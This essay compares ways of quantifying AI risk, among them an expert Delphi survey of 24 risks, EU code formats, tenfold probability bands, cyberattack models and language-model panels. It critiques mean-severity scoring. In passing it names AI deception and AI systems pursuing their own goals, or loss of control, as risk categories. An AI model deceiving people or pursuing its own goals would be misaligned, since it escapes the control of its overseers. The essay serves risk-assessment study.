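NVIDIA's and OWASP's scores cover one product or one flaw at a time. Researchers and governments also want to compare whole categories of AI risk, from fraud to weapons, many of which have few past cases to count. In late 2025, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to compare such categories using probabilities instead of likelihood ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 24 risks.

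### How the experts rated 24 risks

The team ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, and experts could revise their answers in the later rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the team asked how likely each of five levels of harm was to occur over the next five years. Experts divided 100 points among the levels. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech publishes with the data, covers ten kinds of harm, including loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms. These are the limits for physical and financial harm:

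| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

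The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no extra measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
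| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

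Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. Two of those five, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), are not in the top five by mean severity.

### What the mean severity hides

Experts who give a whole distribution don't have to choose between rating a risk's typical outcome and its worst one. An expert with 100 points to allocate can put 5 on catastrophe and the rest on other outcomes. Saeri and colleagues give a similar reason for using distributions, saying that a single estimate "collapses experts' uncertainty about outcomes".

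The mean severity discards much of this information. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results, illustrates the calculation with a risk that has a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm, 30 per cent of minor, 30 per cent of substantial, 15 per cent of severe and 5 per cent of catastrophic. Multiplying each chance by its level number gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

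Catastrophe contributes 0.25 to this figure, or about a tenth of it. In dollars, it contributes at least $5 billion (5 per cent of $100 billion), while the other four levels together contribute at most about $1.5 billion. Catastrophe therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the expected loss.

Averaging level numbers wrongly treats every step as equally large. As an extreme example, a risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm and one with an even chance of level 1 or level 5 harm both have a mean of 3. The first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times as much.

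The mean can also be written using the chances of reaching each level or worse:

mean severity = 1 + P(2 or worse) + P(3 or worse) + P(4 or worse) + P(5)

These chances are points on an exceedance curve, and the formula gives them equal weight. Moving one percentage point of probability from negligible to minor therefore raises the mean by 0.01, as does moving one from severe to catastrophic. The first change adds at most $10,000 to the expected loss, but the second adds at least $900 million.

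The survey's results show how risks with the same mean score can differ in their chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics and weapons and cyberattacks both have a mean of 3.49, but the chance of catastrophe is 4.4 percentage points lower for competitive dynamics. The intervals overlap so much that this gap may only reflect who was on the panel, but the mean would not reveal it even if it were real. Mitigations lowered the mean by similar amounts for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Yet they cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive dynamics and by somewhat less than half for dangerous capabilities.

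The *Severity × Likelihood* chart plots mean severity against the chance of substantial harm or worse. Despite its name, it doesn't multiply the two. That chance is already one of the terms in the mean, so the axes partly measure the same thing, and multiplying them would count it twice.

The main results page, MIT's *Delphi findings*, is better on this point because it ranks risks by their chance of catastrophe unless the reader chooses the mean. But it wrongly labels that chance as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", when it is the average number of points, out of 100, that experts gave to catastrophe. An average of 20 per cent could come from every expert giving catastrophe 20 points, or from a fifth of them giving it all 100. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

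When two risks' exceedance curves cross, as they do for the certain level 3 and the even split, ranking the risks requires deciding how much worse each level is than the one below it. The money limits are a better basis for that decision than the digits 1 to 5.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The headline figure of 10 per cent depends heavily on where level 5 begins. If "casualties" means deaths, level 3 begins at one death or $1 million and level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both boundaries equate a death with $1 million. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 a death. At $1 million a death, its dollar threshold would be $1 trillion.

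If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached. A loss of $100 billion in which nobody dies therefore counts as a catastrophe (level 5), as do the deaths of over a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, also level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

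The wording also leaves open whether the harm must come from a single event. The team first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A harm that costs $10 billion a year totals $50 billion over five years, which falls in the gap between levels 4 and 5. At $20 billion a year, it reaches level 5 without any disaster. One expert, commenting on discrimination, argued that it would be hard to keep the cost below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures.

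The question also doesn't separate harm that AI adds from harm that would have happened anyway. One expert on the panel asked whether to measure absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI. Commenting on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the results, Vasco Grilo similarly asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they hardly changed, AI might merely be associated with these dangers because people now use it in everything. The distinction matters most for risks such as fraud and inequality, which were large before AI.

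The 18 figures can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe either. If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10 per cent would make at least one catastrophe 85 per cent likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they all came from one event, the overall chance could be as low as that of the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated and didn't estimate the combined chance. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

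The panel may have overestimated the risks as well. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do, and that worried experts may be more likely to answer such a survey. They describe the percentages as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. Even so, they argue that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks, such as those for dams.

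For a million deaths, that conclusion would still hold if the experts had greatly overestimated the probability, because few regulators would accept even a 1 per cent chance. The conclusion is much weaker for a loss of $100 billion spread over five years and the whole world, which is less than a thousandth of one year's global output. Asking about deaths and money separately would show which harm the experts had in mind.

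### EU and American wording

Official definitions of risk allow almost any scoring method. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which doesn't have to mean multiplying them. The AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in 2023 similarly calls risk a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The framework is voluntary and prescribes no formula. Saeri and colleagues cite it to support the point that organisations must set priorities because their resources are limited. NIST also cautions that difficulty in measuring an AI risk doesn't show that the risk is high or low.

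The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detailed guidance for the most capable models. Developers can voluntarily follow its safety chapter to meet some of their duties under the AI Act, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Developers who follow it estimate the probability and severity of every "systemic" risk they identify, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm from highly capable models.

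According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the code lets developers give a risk estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, or in "other adequate formats", using words, numbers or both. The code's examples include a score of "moderate", a matrix entry of "unlikely" and "high", and a matrix entry with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

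A likelihood of 1–5 per cent and a loss of €100–500 million imply an expected loss of between €1 million and €25 million, which a regulator can compare with other estimates or check against later events. If one company reports those ranges and another reports "moderate", the regulator can't tell which company's model is more dangerous.

The choice of format also affects the safety margin the code requires. Developers have to leave this margin below the level of risk they consider acceptable, to allow for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. A developer who uses probabilities and thinks the estimate could be three times too low can set the limit at a third of the acceptable chance. With verbal categories, the smallest margin is one whole category, and nobody knows how large that is. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often leave out safety margins.

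### Tenfold bands in a probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into sequences of events, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. For a nuclear plant, they might estimate how often a pipe breaks, how often the emergency cooling then fails, and so on until the core is damaged. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, proposes a version for AI.

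They doubt that engineers can calculate an AI system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, as they would for a power grid. The parts of a neural network don't have separate, well-understood functions, and the system may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their assessors start from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backwards from possible harms. For each path, they record the evidence and assumptions and choose a likelihood band and a severity band. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

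The bands are typically a factor of ten wide because Wisakanto and colleagues think there is too little data for exact probabilities. This use of bands is sensible because they have numerical limits and even steps, so assessors can add the codes.

When assessors multiply several likelihood bands, the result is a very wide band. If a harm requires three steps, each with a chance of 1 to 10 per cent once the previous step has happened, the overall chance could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand, and few decisions would be the same at both ends of that range.

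Both extremes are unlikely, because all three chances would have to be at the same end of their bands. If the assessor considers every value within a band equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and the three errors are independent, the overall chance has a 90 per cent probability of lying between about 5 and 214 in a million, a 46-fold range instead of a thousandfold one. But if the assessor misjudged all three steps for the same reason, perhaps by underestimating how quickly AI systems improve, the 46-fold range would be too narrow.

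### Models of specific harms

Another approach is to model a few harms in much more detail. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has developed one such method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. Analysts first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI system that could pass particular tests. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the estimate of total risk.

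A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the baseline adds:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $24 million |

AI adds $14 million a year. Grilo wanted this kind of estimate, which couldn't be obtained from the Delphi survey. Extra attempts alone would add $5 million and the higher success rate alone would add $6 million, but together they add more because the factors multiply. A defence that brought the success rate back to 5 per cent would save $9 million. The product would be too low if AI helped most with the most damaging attacks.

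The result depends on a few people's judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine attack scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in its Delphi study on how much AI helps attackers. One expert with relevant experience reviewed each baseline. Language models supplied many of the estimates of AI's effect, and a single expert checked all of these for implausible values. That check would probably miss a bias shared by the whole set.

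The least supported step is the one from a test score to a real attack. In an earlier study by Murray and colleagues, experts saw a hacking exercise and assumed it was the hardest one a language model could solve. They then estimated the chance that someone using the model would succeed in developing malware, given a baseline of 25 per cent without it. Nobody has observed how a model's test results relate to that chance, so the experts had to guess. Ziosi and colleagues consider the link between test results and real harm an open problem, because real tasks have vaguer goals and messier conditions than tests do.

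These models suit harms with a record of past cases, such as ransomware, and decisions about particular safeguards. They take too much work to cover all 24 of the Delphi study's risks. Wisakanto and colleagues' bands can cover more risks, and an organisation could use them to decide which harms to model in full.

### AI Harmonics and purely ordinal severity

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoid severity numbers, which they argue are often arbitrary. They point out that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often give the same incident different severity ratings. *AI Harmonics* uses only the order of severity levels, which it takes from people's judgements about incidents reported in another public database. Its index is based on the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, and shows how strongly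 each kind of harm is concentrated at particular severity levels. Political and physical harms scored highest on this index.

If an index uses only the order of the levels, renumbering them can't change the result, but the index still makes an assumption about the spacing between them. Vei and colleagues say that on ordinal data, their index and the older Criticality Index, which averages the ranks of incidents, are linear transformations of each other. An average of ranks treats the steps between ranks as equal, so it has the same weakness as the Delphi study's mean severity.

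This relationship also undermines one of their checks. They treat a strong correlation between the two indices as confirmation that theirs works, but if one index is a linear transformation of the other, they must correlate perfectly whether or not either measures anything useful. Their tests with altered severity orders and noisy ratings are better evidence, since the ranking of harms stayed stable.

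Disagreement between curators is a problem for ordinal scales too, because two people who can't agree whether an incident was "minor" or "severe" disagree about how to rank it. The method can help a regulator decide which existing harms to deal with first, but it can't be applied to a kind of harm that has never happened, because there are no incidents to rank.

### Numbers for harms without precedent

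Researchers disagree most about those harms. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of experts convened by the University of Oxford, recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by the chance of a stated amount of harm, where analysts can model it. Its best example is cyberattacks, because organisations already report incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones. Where the error bars would be "unacceptably large", it recommends using descriptions of scenarios instead and reserving the top tier for a scenario that has fully come true. Where that is impossible too, it recommends basing the tiers on what the systems can do.

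They put loss of control over AI in the difficult group because its possible outcomes vary so much. Variation alone isn't a good reason, since a distribution can show it. For AI systems that pursue their own goals, for example, the Delphi panel spread its points across all five levels and put the chance of catastrophe with mitigations at 9 per cent. The lack of evidence is a better reason. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks like this one, which have no historical rates, than about risks such as cybercrime.

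Caputo and colleagues also call damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment "inherently qualitative". This is only partly true. The Delphi study's scale, for example, uses the number of people affected by a privacy breach, which is a quantity even if nobody agrees on a price for the harm. It is harder to see what anyone would count to measure the collapse of democratic norms.

Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious about numbers in general, warning that scores can hide uncertainty and encourage "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and that one risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios. They don't propose a solution. Their warning applies at least as strongly to verbal ratings.

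Whether error bars are unacceptably large depends on the decision. A safeguard that costs $500 million and halves the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe pays for itself if the chance without it is above 1 per cent. Experts whose estimates range from 5 to 25 per cent disagree a great deal, but the safeguard is worth buying on any of their estimates. If reasonable estimates range from 0.1 to 20 per cent, they don't settle whether to buy it, and a developer should say so instead of reporting an average. A developer who refuses to give any number still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and so acts as if the chance were above or below 1 per cent.

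Better estimates would help, but the expert panels that produce them are slow. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, and a major study of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts several years. Lorenz and Fritz used language models as panellists partly for this reason. An analyst can rerun such a panel whenever the evidence changes, or remove a piece of evidence to see whether the estimate depended on it.

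Lorenz and Fritz accept that nobody can directly check estimates of unobservable risks. They propose that any reliable estimator should be accurate on similar questions with known answers and should improve when given relevant evidence. The simulated panels did well on both counts. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI agents and the security tests, the correlation between estimated and true success rates was −0.22 on one security test and −0.40 on another. With full information, it rose to 0.97 and 0.92.

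A panel with no other information can produce negative figures because it will guess something close to the average of the agents it can see, and that average is lower when the hidden agent is a good one. The improvement is still large. On a third test, which covered finding, exploiting and fixing flaws, the panels' overall correlation was above 0.9, partly because some of these tasks are easier than others. Within a single type of task, it was 0.71.

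Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, as far ahead as 2300. Across this and two cybersecurity studies, the simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions. They differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human panels were also least certain. Agreement is weak evidence because language models are trained on much of the literature that experts read.

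On one of the security tests, the panels made their largest errors when they had to extrapolate to a hidden agent that was better than every agent they had seen. This result is the most relevant to unprecedented harms, because estimating what a more capable AI system might do to the world requires the same kind of extrapolation, usually without a known success rate that could be used to correct the estimate.
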